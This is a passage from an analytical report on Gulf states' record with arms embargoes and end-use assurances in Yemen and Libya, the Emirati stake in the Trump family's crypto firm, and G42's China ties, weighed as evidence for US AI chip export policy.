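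The UAE's foreign ministry gave a different account in its *UAE Statement on Ongoing Developments in Yemen* (2025). It said that the shipment contained no weapons, that the vehicles were for Emirati forces in Yemen, and that Saudi Arabia knew about them and had agreed with the UAE that they would not leave the port. It also denied that the UAE had directed any Yemeni group to threaten the Saudi border.

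Neither government is neutral, and al-Maliki's claims about the cargo came from the side that had just bombed it. But the Emirati account is odd, because vehicles that could not leave the port would have been of little use to counterterrorism teams elsewhere in the country. The restriction may have been temporary, but the UAE did not explain it in its statement.

Rashad al-Alimi, the head of the leadership council, cancelled the defence pact with the UAE and gave its forces 24 hours to leave. The UAE announced its withdrawal the same day and said on 3 January that it was complete. Saudi-backed troops retook both provinces with little resistance, and three council members who had defended the Emirati presence welcomed Riyadh's plan for southern talks. The STC's leader, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, fled to Abu Dhabi. Hadramawt's governor later said that weapons and explosives linked to the UAE had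 been found at Mukalla's airport. The Emirati defence ministry denied this (Gulf News, *UAE categorically denies allegations and false claims*).

### Rivals and partners again in 2026

Sultan al-Aradah, a member of the leadership council, credited Riyadh with preventing another civil war (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia saved Yemen from another civil war, says top official*, 2026). The Houthis did not exploit the Emirati departure at first. Dahlgren (2026), in *Yemen After the Saudi-Emirati Split*, took this as a sign that Riyadh might have reached an understanding with them. Any such understanding had failed by July 2026, when Yemen's government bombed Sanaa airport, the Houthis blamed its Saudi backers and threatened retaliation (Al-Monitor, *Yemen govt says hit Sanaa airport, Houthis attack Saudi Arabia*, 2026), and full-scale war resumed.

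The Houthis then advanced along the Red Sea coast to the Bab al-Mandab strait. To push them back, Saudi Arabia needed the Giants Brigades, whose funding the UAE had cut off in January. On 29 September Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice president, met the Saudi crown prince in Riyadh. Within a week the brigades had helped retake positions around the strait under Saudi air cover (Al Salah, *Southern Separatist Fighters Are Driving Saudi Gains Against the Houthis*, 2026). In mid-October unnamed sources in Yemen said the UAE had agreed to resume its payments in return for Saudi air support (i24NEWS, *UAE to resume funding anti-Houthi forces in southern Yemen*, 2026).

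The reconciliation looks shallow. The STC had not agreed to fight beyond the old southern border, and separatists were demanding a referendum on independence. Giustozzi (2026), in *Networking the desert*, judged the Saudi–Emirati rivalry to be the anti-Houthi camp's greatest weakness and thought only Saudi money seemed to hold the coalition together. By late November the Houthis were about 60 kilometres from Aden, the government's interim capital, and Saudi Arabia faced weekly attacks on landmarks, including office towers in Riyadh (Gulf Times, *Yemen war can end 'tomorrow' if Houthis come to the table*, 2026). On 30 November the Houthis announced that they had sent Riyadh a ceasefire proposal through Oman and received no reply (Hürriyet Daily News, *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*).

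### American weapons in militia hands

Yemen also offers a close precedent for a buyer breaking an end-use assurance, which American arms sales normally require. In February 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had given American armoured vehicles and other weapons to Yemeni militias, including the Giants Brigades, and that some vehicles had reached the Houthis.

The UAE denied violating its agreements. An Emirati official told CNN that the brigades were under direct Emirati supervision and that the vehicles therefore remained in the coalition's collective possession. A host could make the same argument after letting an affiliated company use a restricted cluster, so an assurance about chips would need to specify which affiliates count as outsiders.

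The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the State Department could not show it had investigated any possible unauthorised use of American equipment by Saudi Arabia or the UAE in Yemen. The Pentagon had administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two countries between 2015 and 2021.

### Libya under the arms embargo

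The UN Security Council has restricted arms transfers to Libya since the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi in February 2011. After 2014 the country split between rival authorities. Turkey and Qatar supported the UN-recognised government that took office in Tripoli in 2016. The UAE, Egypt and Russia backed Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east.

In 2017 the UN's expert panel on Libya reported that the UAE had supplied Haftar's forces with aircraft and armoured vehicles and had expanded an air base at al-Khadim, in eastern Libya. Belarus confirmed that it had sold the attack helicopters to the UAE, so the panel could trace them further than investigators have publicly traced the howitzers in Darfur.

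Haftar attacked Tripoli in April 2019, supported by Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones. The panel identified their missile as the Blue Arrow 7, which only China, Kazakhstan and the UAE were known to use. The short list of possible suppliers and the Emirati-built base in Haftar's territory strongly suggest that the UAE provided the drones.

Another discovery that year shows how such reasoning can fail. Tripoli's fighters captured American Javelin anti-tank missiles from Haftar's forces, in crates whose markings pointed to a sale to the UAE. The UAE denied owning the missiles, and within two weeks France admitted buying them.

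The evidence linking the UAE to Russia's Wagner Group, a mercenary company that also fought for Haftar, is weaker. In November 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported a US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the UAE might be paying some of Wagner's costs in Libya. The public report did not include the evidence behind the assessment. If the assessment was right, the UAE, a close US partner, was helping to fund a Russian force.

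The UAE denied violating the embargo and said it supported a political settlement. Turkey, which sent drones, armoured vehicles and Syrian fighters to Tripoli, argued that the recognised government had asked for its help, but the embargo still required UN approval for such deliveries. In December 2019 the panel named Turkey, the UAE and Jordan as regular suppliers that made little effort to hide it, and in 2021 it called the embargo "totally ineffective".

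The Security Council punished none of the three. In November 2020 the Trump administration notified Congress of a $23 billion sale of F-35 fighters, drones and munitions to the UAE. The UAE's conduct in Libya had not been enough to stop the deal, but it later stalled, partly because of American concern about Chinese technology in the UAE. This suggests that Washington would respond more firmly to a violation involving China.

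### Qatar's clients and the blockade

Qatar had broken the Libyan embargo years earlier. The UN panel found that it flew weapons to the rebels in 2011, while NATO was bombing Gaddafi's forces. Qatar said it had sent arms only for its own personnel. American officials initially tolerated the shipments but later feared that Islamist militants were receiving some of the weapons.

In Syria, Qatar financed rebels against Bashar al-Assad, including Islamist groups. It has also hosted the political leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement, and sent money to Gaza while Hamas governed it. Qatar says it opened the Hamas office at Washington's request and that the money paid for aid, fuel and salaries. Israel's government approved the transfers, so they are hard to describe as covert support.

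Qatar's neighbours made such ties their main public reason for isolating it. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations and closed their airspace and ports to Qatari traffic. Saudi Arabia also closed Qatar's only land border. Qatar lost its place in the Yemen coalition. The four governments issued 13 demands, including that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base, and cut ties with the Muslim Brotherhood.

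The crisis had begun when hackers posted fake inflammatory remarks attributed to the emir on the website of Qatar's state news agency. The *Washington Post* later reported, citing US intelligence officials, that the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. Trump publicly sided with the blockading states at first, although Qatar hosted the largest American air base in the region. Qatar found new supply routes through Turkey, Iran and Oman. The blockade ended in January 2021 with Al Jazeera still broadcasting and the Turkish base still open.

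### The Gulf governments' defence

The threats these governments cite are real. By Al-Dawsari's count, the Houthis launched nearly 1,000 missile strikes and 350 drone attacks on Saudi territory between 2015 and 2022. They also killed three people in Abu Dhabi in January 2022. Al-Qaeda held Mukalla for a year until Emirati-backed forces drove it out in April 2016 with American help. The UAE entered Yemen at the recognised government's request, as the Emirati foreign ministry stresses.

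The United States was a partner in much of this. In Yemen, it refuelled coalition aircraft until late 2018 and supplied bombs and intelligence. Trump telephoned Haftar during the attack on Tripoli and praised his role in fighting terrorism. Despite the UN embargo, a Gulf official could reasonably say that his government had correctly understood what Washington wanted.

This defence explains why the Gulf states intervened better than it explains how they behaved once they had. Neither Houthi missiles nor al-Qaeda's presence in Yemen explains giving American vehicles to militias or running a secret supply line to Haftar. But American tolerance does weaken the comparison with chips, because governments that ignored an unenforced UN embargo might still respect an American licence. Washington has also imposed penalties at times, as when President Biden suspended sales of offensive weapons to Saudi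 Arabia in 2021 over Yemen. He lifted the suspension in 2024.

How the Gulf states treat the forces they back has less bearing on AI. The UAE stopped paying the Giants Brigades in January 2026 and reportedly agreed to resume in October, once it needed them. An American cloud company is far less dependent on its host state than the Brigades are on the UAE, since it can withhold software, support and new chips. A local start-up that relies on a sovereign fund for money and on the same state for computing time would be more exposed to a similar cutoff.

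### Rival hosts

A guarantee from Abu Dhabi does not bind Riyadh or Doha. If the UAE promised Washington to keep Chinese military contractors off its chips, and kept that promise, a contractor could still try to rent computing time in Saudi Arabia through a company that Emirati inspectors had no authority to examine. Washington would need a separate promise about customers from each host. No regional body is likely to enforce a common rule, since even the Gulf states' own alliance, the Gulf Cooperation Council, could not prevent three of its members from blockading a fourth.

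Competition could also weaken the checks. The two countries want many of the same investors and cloud customers, and a host that screens less strictly may fill its data centres sooner. There is no public evidence that either has relaxed its screening for this reason. Uniform minimum rules would remove the incentive to do so, whereas separate agreements let each government demand any concession the other has won.

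The rivalry weakens the case for developers to use one Gulf state as a backup for another. A company might run a service in Abu Dhabi and keep a second copy in Riyadh in case the first site failed. The second copy would help in a power cut, but a new blockade could stop engineers and spare parts from travelling between the sites, and either government might order companies to cut data links. Saudi ministries might also hesitate to store sensitive records in a building that Emirati police could enter.

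The rivalry has one advantage for enforcement, which is that each government has a reason to expose the other. Within three days of the ships' arrival at Mukalla, Saudi Arabia made detailed allegations about them, including that they had switched off their tracking. A similar tip about a suspicious customer in an Emirati data centre could reach Washington long before a UN panel or a human rights group identified the customer. Such a tip could also be fabricated, as the remarks of 2017 were, so American inspectors would have reason to check it against the data centre's usage logs. They can do so only if the host has already agreed to give them access.

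## Emirati money and the Trump family's crypto company

If American inspectors caught a Gulf state breaking a promise about chips, the president would ultimately decide whether to punish it. In January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed agreed to buy almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Over the next 18 months, the US government gave Sheikh Tahnoon's AI companies most of what they wanted. The payments are well documented, but their influence on chip policy is much less clear.

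### The secret stake

World Liberty's co-founders include Trump's three sons and two sons of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). The company launched in 2024 with plans for lending and borrowing in cryptocurrency. When it sold the stake, its only product was its own digital token.

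The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the sale on 31 January 2026, a year after the signing. EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture* (2026) names the buyer as Aryam Investment 1, which agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent. Eric Trump, one of the president's sons, signed the contract. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) says that $187 million of the first $250 million instalment went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to Witkoff's family.

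World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, confirmed the sale and defended the company's right to raise capital like any other private firm. The reported payments do not fit well with raising capital for the company because, if the figures are right, the two families took at least 87 percent of the first instalment, leaving no more than $32 million for the business.

Weiss (2026) reported in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* that the two men who signed for Sheikh Tahnoon also held top positions at G42. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, was an adviser to World Liberty. In May 2025, the month of the Gulf chip deals, *Fortune* asked Eric Trump whether G42 had invested in the company. He would not name the investors but said they were "pretty meaningful". Members of Congress and the public therefore judged the chip deals without knowing that the president's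 family and the head of G42 were business partners.

### How USD1 earns money

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. When a customer pays a dollar for a token, the issuer invests the dollar in something safe, such as short-term US government debt, and keeps the interest until someone returns the token.

World Liberty launched a stablecoin, USD1, in March 2025. That month MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, announced a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. On 1 May it emerged that MGX would pay in USD1, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026).

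The Trumps did not receive $2 billion. The money bought MGX a share of Binance, and World Liberty owes the dollars in its reserves to whoever holds the tokens. World Liberty gains the interest:

annual income = reserves × interest rate = $2 billion × 4% = $80 million

Short-term US government debt paid slightly more than 4 percent in spring 2025. A change of one percentage point would raise or lower the annual interest income by $20 million, and World Liberty has to cover its costs from that income. If it divided the whole $80 million among its shareholders in proportion to their stakes, Aryam, another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies, would get about $39 million, or nearly half the benefit of MGX's choice.

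The income lasts only while the tokens remain in circulation. Binance, which had its own interests in Washington, received the tokens and could redeem them, so it had some control over the Trump family's earnings. Public Citizen's *Conflict Coin* (2026) describes World Liberty as heavily dependent on Binance, which had pleaded guilty to helping Iran evade sanctions. Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, in October 2025, and told CBS News that he did not know who Zhao was.

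Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said that MGX had chosen USD1 and that Binance had given the coin no special treatment. MGX could presumably have paid by bank transfer or in a larger stablecoin, so its choice of USD1 needs more explanation than the investment does.

### The sequence of deals and decisions

In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren and four other senior Democratic senators listed the stake alongside later US decisions and asked for hearings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the official grounds for the most recent decision, the July 2026 export rule. The business relationship grew after that rule. The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheikh Tahnoon and co-investors hold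 49 percent of the holding company through which World Liberty is seeking a bank charter.

| Date | Deal or decision | Sum or quantity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | $500 million | Bloomberg News |
| March to May 2025 | MGX invests in Binance, using USD1 | $2 billion | FintecDaily |
| May 2025 | United States approves arms sales to the UAE | $1.4 billion | Senate Banking Committee |
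| May 2025 | United States and UAE sign an AI framework | Reportedly 500,000 chips a year | Bureau of Industry and Security for the signing |
| November 2025 | United States licenses chips for G42 | 35,000 chips, worth over $1 billion | Senate Banking Committee |
| January 2026 | MGX buys a stake in TikTok's US business | Not given | Senate Banking Committee |
| July 2026 | US rule lets the UAE government and approved companies receive AI chips without licences | No fixed quantity | Bureau of Industry and Security |
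| August 2026 | Report of the stake in World Liberty's planned bank | 49% | The Block |

### Evidence of a bargain

A corrupt bargain would probably leave traces. The payment and the favour might come close together, the same people might handle both, and policy might change in ways the official reasons did not explain. A message or witness linking the payment to the favour would be far better evidence than any of these.

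The timing suggests a bargain, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The chip deals came four months after the stake, but rescinding the Diffusion Rule helped some 150 countries, and Saudi companies announced large chip deals on the same presidential tour. Licences for the UAE then came slowly. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly approved the first sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, but only a "first batch" had reached it before July 2026. These delays count against a bargain struck in January 2025, though Just Security also describes resistance within the bureaucracy, which could have delayed a promised favour too.

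The evidence of access is stronger. Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump at the White House in 2025, and his lieutenants were involved in both G42 and World Liberty. Jaramillo's *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that two senior officers of Tahnoon's companies joined World Liberty's board after he had pressed Washington for chips.

Witkoff's role is disputed. Senators Warren and Elissa Slotkin wrote that he had advocated chip exports to the UAE, but a person close to him told reporters that he was only briefed on the G42 talks. Fortune (2025) reported in October, five months after the chip framework, that he still owned some of World Liberty's cryptocurrency. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said in February 2026 that Witkoff had divested from the company. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Bill Keating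 asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had discussed the UAE's chip controls with Witkoff. Kessler declined to comment.

No public message or witness account shows that the crypto deal was made in exchange for the chip deal. A *New York Times* investigation in September 2025 found no explicit quid pro quo but did find that the two deals overlapped in previously unknown ways, according to CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*. The failure to find a quid pro quo is less reassuring because the *Times* published its investigation four months before the 49 percent stake became public.

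Saudi Arabia and Qatar offer a rough comparison. Both have put money into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and a peace envoy. The firm manages about $6.16 billion, roughly 99 percent of it from foreign investors, according to a letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026). Saudi and Qatari buyers still need chip licences. Money for a president's relatives has therefore not been enough to win the same status as the UAE, though it may have helped the UAE get it.

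### The accusers and the accused

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the stake "corruption, plain and simple" in February 2026. When the July rule appeared, she cited Trump's financial disclosure and said he had made $263 million from the deal. *Wyden, Senate Democratic Leaders Blast Trump Family Greed Following New Financial Disclosures*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, puts Trump's crypto income in the first year of his second term at about $1.4 billion, and notes that the disclosure names the other owners of World Liberty only as "Third Parties".

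Chris McGuire, a former senior US export control official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, reportedly went further and said the only explanation for the rule was that "the UAE paid for it". The quote comes from *Why The Middle East Ai Arms Race Just Got A Green Light*, a web article of doubtful reliability. Even if the quote is accurate, McGuire was inferring payment from the apparent lack of other reasons, and that inference fails if another explanation accounts for the rule.

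Wachsman called any link between the stake and chip policy "100% false". He said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the sale or had been involved in the company since taking office. The White House said that the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. World Liberty and the White House were still denying any conflict in late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

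The Emirati side has said much less. G42 did not immediately respond to *Fortune* when the story broke, and CNN's report included no response from the UAE embassy. BIS cites an Emirati commitment to prevent diversion and misuse of the chips.

Trump's own account supports only part of the White House defence. Asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2026 whether he was a co-owner of World Liberty, he replied "That's correct", according to Raw Story's *Trump cornered on '60 Minutes' over family business interests* (2026). He added that he knew nothing about it, though the interviewer had just told him that investors connected to the UAE government own part of the company. A conflict of interest requires only that he know whose decisions affect his income, even if he knows little about the company's daily business.

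### A reward for help against Iran

The official explanation for the July rule is the war with Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department credited the UAE with a key role in the operation and with decades of work against Iran's allies. The department also cited trade and Emirati investment. *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs, 2026), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National*, presented the rule in much the same way.

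This explanation fits the rule's timing better than the stake does, because the rule came five months after the war began and 18 months after the contract with World Liberty. The partnership also predates the stake, as the Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and Abu Dhabi had lobbied for better export status for years, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* explains that the rule cites an American export control officer in the UAE as a safeguard against diversion.

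Israel's treatment weakens the case that the war explains the UAE's new status, because Israel carried out the strikes with the United States but did not receive the same status. The UAE is also the only member of its new country group that does not belong to the international export control agreements. And the war is a better reason for easing controls on drones and satellites than for promising to "favorably review" chip applications for MGX.

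*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a report originally from CNBC, found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it. That is true but not very informative, because an official notice would be unlikely to mention such influence. Just Security thinks officials probably wanted to reward a wartime supporter and revive stalled investments, and that the family's financial ties may also have helped. This seems the most plausible reading, and it does not require a bargain. Public evidence cannot show how much the ties mattered.

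### A Qatari aircraft and older forms of influence

In May 2025 the US Defense Department accepted a Boeing 747-8 from Qatar, worth about $400 million, for use as a presidential aircraft. Trump said that after he left office the plane would go to his presidential library and he would not fly on it. Qatar described the gift as a transaction between governments.

The aircraft was worth more than twice what the Trump family entities reportedly received in Aryam's first instalment, but it was given as public property and the family could not spend it. Congress and journalists could debate the gift before the Pentagon accepted it, while people outside the World Liberty deal had no chance to debate that deal beforehand.

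Gulf governments had long used more familiar methods of influence in Washington, including lobbying and donations to think tanks. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires lobbyists for foreign governments to disclose their clients, fees and contacts. The *Washington Post* reported in 2022 that the UAE had spent more than $154 million on lobbyists since 2016, and that American intelligence analysts had described Emirati efforts to steer US policy by legal and illegal means. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported a $14.8 million Qatari donation to Brookings and an Emirati gift of more than $1 million towards CSIS's headquarters. Both think tanks write about Gulf policy, and both said that donors did not control their research.

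Prosecutors have had mixed results in cases of undisclosed foreign influence. In 2022 a jury acquitted Thomas Barrack, who had chaired Trump's first inaugural committee, of acting as an unregistered Emirati agent. Richard Olson, a former US ambassador to the UAE, pleaded guilty that year to offences that included illegal lobbying for Qatar. In 2024 a jury convicted Senator Bob Menendez of taking bribes, partly for actions that benefited Qatar. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring criminal foreign-agent cases only over conduct resembling traditional espionage.

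The stake in World Liberty avoids most of these rules. Buying shares does not make a foreign official a lobbyist, so Sheikh Tahnoon did not have to register the purchase. The sums are also much larger than in Trump's first term. CREW, an ethics watchdog that has sued Trump, estimates in *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026) that he received $13.6 million from foreign governments over those four years. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) notes that foreign governments could rent only a limited number of hotel rooms. The Trump entities' reported share of Aryam's first instalment was nearly 14 times CREW's estimate.

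### Chip policy without an independent judge

Export control depends on someone being able to refuse a licence. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, and disagreements can go up through several committees to the president. The government keeps most applications confidential, and Congress has largely exempted licensing decisions from ordinary court review. These arrangements protect trade secrets and allow quick decisions, but outsiders must rely heavily on the good faith of the people who decide.

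Federal law makes it a crime for most officials to act on matters that affect their own finances. The president is exempt, because a president who withdrew from every such matter might be unable to govern. The White House can therefore be right that Trump broke no conflict-of-interest law, even though he still has a conflict of interest.

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause separately forbids the president to accept payments or other benefits from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without the consent of Congress. Sheikh Tahnoon is both a prince and a government official, but lawyers can still argue over whether business income counts and whether Aryam acts for the state. The clause may also apply only to payments made after the inauguration. The Supreme Court dismissed the emoluments cases from Trump's first term as moot without answering the main legal questions.

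A court might answer them in a new case. On 22 October 2026 J. Benjamin Greenberg sued Trump, World Liberty and Witkoff on behalf of Circle, a competing stablecoin issuer in which he owns shares. He argues that the Emirati deals violated the clause and harmed Circle's business. World Liberty says that it follows all US laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*).

The financial tie weakens deterrence even if Trump never promised anything. To use invented numbers, suppose inspectors would detect 80 percent of serious violations in Emirati data centres, and Abu Dhabi thinks Washington would punish half of those detected. Abu Dhabi would then expect a 40 percent chance of punishment for a violation. If it comes to believe that the president would punish only one in ten detected violations, because cutting off G42 would hurt a business partner, that chance falls to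 8 percent. More inspectors could then do little to deter violations, since even perfect detection would raise the chance only to 10 percent.

Trump might punish the UAE anyway, and he has turned on business partners before. But officials who suspected a violation would have to decide whether to tell him that his family's largest outside investor may have broken the rules. If he chose leniency for sound reasons, such as the war with Iran, outsiders couldn't tell whether he had acted for those reasons or out of self-interest.

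The UAE also loses, because an approval that looks purchased is easy for the next administration to withdraw. Just Security considers the July rule vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington. On 18 November 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) ordered Eric Trump to preserve his records on World Liberty and promised to investigate in the new Congress. Those records could settle whether anyone discussed chips during the sale, but the president will still have a conflict of interest in decisions about G42 as long as his family and Sheikh Tahnoon own World Liberty together.

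## G42, China and the Microsoft agreement of 2024

Before Sheikh Tahnoon's companies did business with the Trump family, the Biden administration pressed one of them, G42, to break with its Chinese partners in exchange for American chips. G42 removed Chinese equipment, gave up its shares in Chinese companies and accepted Microsoft as a part-owner. G42's promises resemble the ones Washington now relies on for AI chips more closely than the UAE's statements about Sudan do, and outsiders can check some of them.

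### DarkMatter and ToTok

Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a news site that examined G42's corporate records in late 2023. The Emirati sovereign fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake both invested in it. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, studied in Hawaii and became chief technology officer of the American software company MicroStrategy. In 2015 he moved to the UAE to run Pegasus, a subsidiary of the cybersecurity firm DarkMatter. (It has no connection with the Israeli spyware of the same name.) He later gave up his US citizenship and became an Emirati citizen.

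DarkMatter also hacked for the Emirati state. Its Project Raven team included more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. Three of them helped develop Karma, a tool for breaking into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Emirati officials used it to spy on dissidents, reporters and opposition leaders, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Record. In 2021, the three settled US criminal charges over their work, so court documents support this part of the story.

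It is less clear how much of DarkMatter went into G42. CSIS writes that DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019 and that G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. The *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of G42 in July 2026. According to a summary by the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva, *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, Xiao founded G42 on the remains of DarkMatter. That cannot be quite right if G42 already existed in 2018, before DarkMatter dissolved. But some of the people were certainly the same. Xiao and Zhou Xiaodong, the technology chief of G42's data-analysis company Presight, had both worked at Pegasus.

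ToTok was a messaging app that became popular in the UAE in 2019, and the security research site Objective-See noted that it had been the top trending app in Dubai. In December that year the *New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was using it to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. The Wire China reports that Xiao and G42 were involved in creating the app, and that ToTok's executives said it used technology from a Beijing company, Yeecall. One of the app's founders denied that it was a spying tool. Examining a phone could not show whether the government was spying, because a messaging app can collect contacts and locations with the ordinary permissions users grant it, and whether a government reads that data depends on who has access to the servers.

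### Business with China

Much of G42's business with China was public. Pegasus agreed in 2017 to develop smart-city and public-safety technology with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which the United States put under export restrictions two years later. G42 later opened two subsidiaries in China, both run by a former executive of Yitu, an AI firm that the United States had sanctioned over the surveillance of Uyghurs. During the pandemic, G42 ran a vaccine trial with the Chinese company Sinopharm and announced a Covid testing laboratory with BGI, a Chinese genomics company. Its $10 billion investment fund, 42X, hired a manager for a Shanghai office in 2023 and bought $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

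Some of these dealings were more worrying than others. ByteDance was worth more than $200 billion at the time, so G42 owned less than 0.05% of it and could hardly have influenced the company. Huawei mattered more because it supplied much of the infrastructure in G42's data centres, and the engineers who maintain a network may be able to see what passes through it. Presight raised a different concern. According to *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, a *Wired* feature reposted by Wildcats and Black Sheep, it sold police forces surveillance software that closely resembled systems used in China.

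G42 told The Wire China that it worked with "leading companies and institutions with shared values" and that clients had responded well. It did not address the specific ties.

### What US officials and Congress alleged

In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that American officials feared G42 could pass advanced US technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon, according to The Decoder. The *Times* relied on unnamed officials, as Fortune (2023) noted, and the intelligence remained secret.

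On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), made some of the same accusations in public. He wrote to the commerce secretary that Xiao belonged to a network of companies that "materially support" China's military and its human rights abuses. He asked her to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American exporters cannot supply without a licence.

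The letter mixes good and weak evidence. Company records support its account of G42's Chinese subsidiaries and its dealings with BGI and Huawei. Its claim about Xiao's network relies on documents that the committee had reviewed but did not attach. Some of the evidence is guilt by association, as when the letter asks for an investigation of an AI scientist who had moved from Los Angeles to Beijing, partly because he had lectured at the same conferences as the head of an Abu Dhabi university. G42 answered such accusations by saying it had already cut its ties with China.

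The gravest allegation against G42 became public in October 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported on US intelligence from 2022. According to that intelligence, G42 had supplied technology to Huawei that China's military then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reports second-hand that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. The article contains no reply from G42. The sources did not establish whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

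If the intelligence was right, G42 supplied useful technology to China before receiving large numbers of American chips, and a sale to a Chinese company was enough to help the Chinese military, whatever G42 intended. But the public has seen no document, and unnamed officials who oppose chip exports would have had a reason to talk to the press in October 2025, when Washington was deciding whether to license chips for G42.

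### Huawei out, shares moved

The pressure on G42 began before newspapers reported any of this. In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. When the sheikh visited the United States in June, American officials gave him a list of demands that included an independent audit of G42, and he agreed to it, according to Nasha Niva.

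Estevez concluded after another visit that G42 was keeping its word. Others in the administration doubted it, so the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover to assess whether G42 could be trusted. Gannon also ended up telling the Emiratis what Washington wanted them to change, according to The Jerusalem Post. When American intelligence contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared.

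Telling G42 which violations had been found got problems fixed, but it also showed the company what American intelligence could detect. This made G42's improved record hard to interpret. It could mean that the company had cut its Chinese ties, or that the remaining ones were in places American intelligence was not watching.

*无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, drew on the same *Wall Street Journal* investigation but reached a more flattering conclusion, that American spies had searched everywhere and confirmed nothing beyond regular business. This is hard to reconcile with Gannon's repeated warnings, but none of the summaries of the investigation describes American chips reaching China through G42.

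In December 2023 Xiao announced that G42 would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, saying, "We are in a position where we have to make a choice" (Fortune, 2023). G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, while the *Wall Street Journal* put the Huawei equipment that G42 removed at $150 million. G42's figure may be higher partly because it includes other Chinese suppliers and counts old machines at their purchase price, since a G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had lost considerable value. Neither figure comes from a published audit. Microsoft officials said their own staff had visited G42 sites and watched workers strip out Huawei equipment. This is better evidence of removal than either figure, though Microsoft badly wanted the deal to go ahead.

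The sale of the Chinese shares is much less convincing. G42 said it had sold its holdings in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. The following February its 42X fund said it had "divested from all its investments in China". In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. G42 no longer owned the shares, as it had said, but Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled them.

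China did not publicly object to the removal of its equipment, although it had retaliated when other countries did something similar. CSIS thinks this could point to a quiet understanding between Beijing and Abu Dhabi. The lack of a public objection is weak evidence of one, because Beijing might instead have decided that a dispute over one company was not worth damaging its trade with the UAE.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

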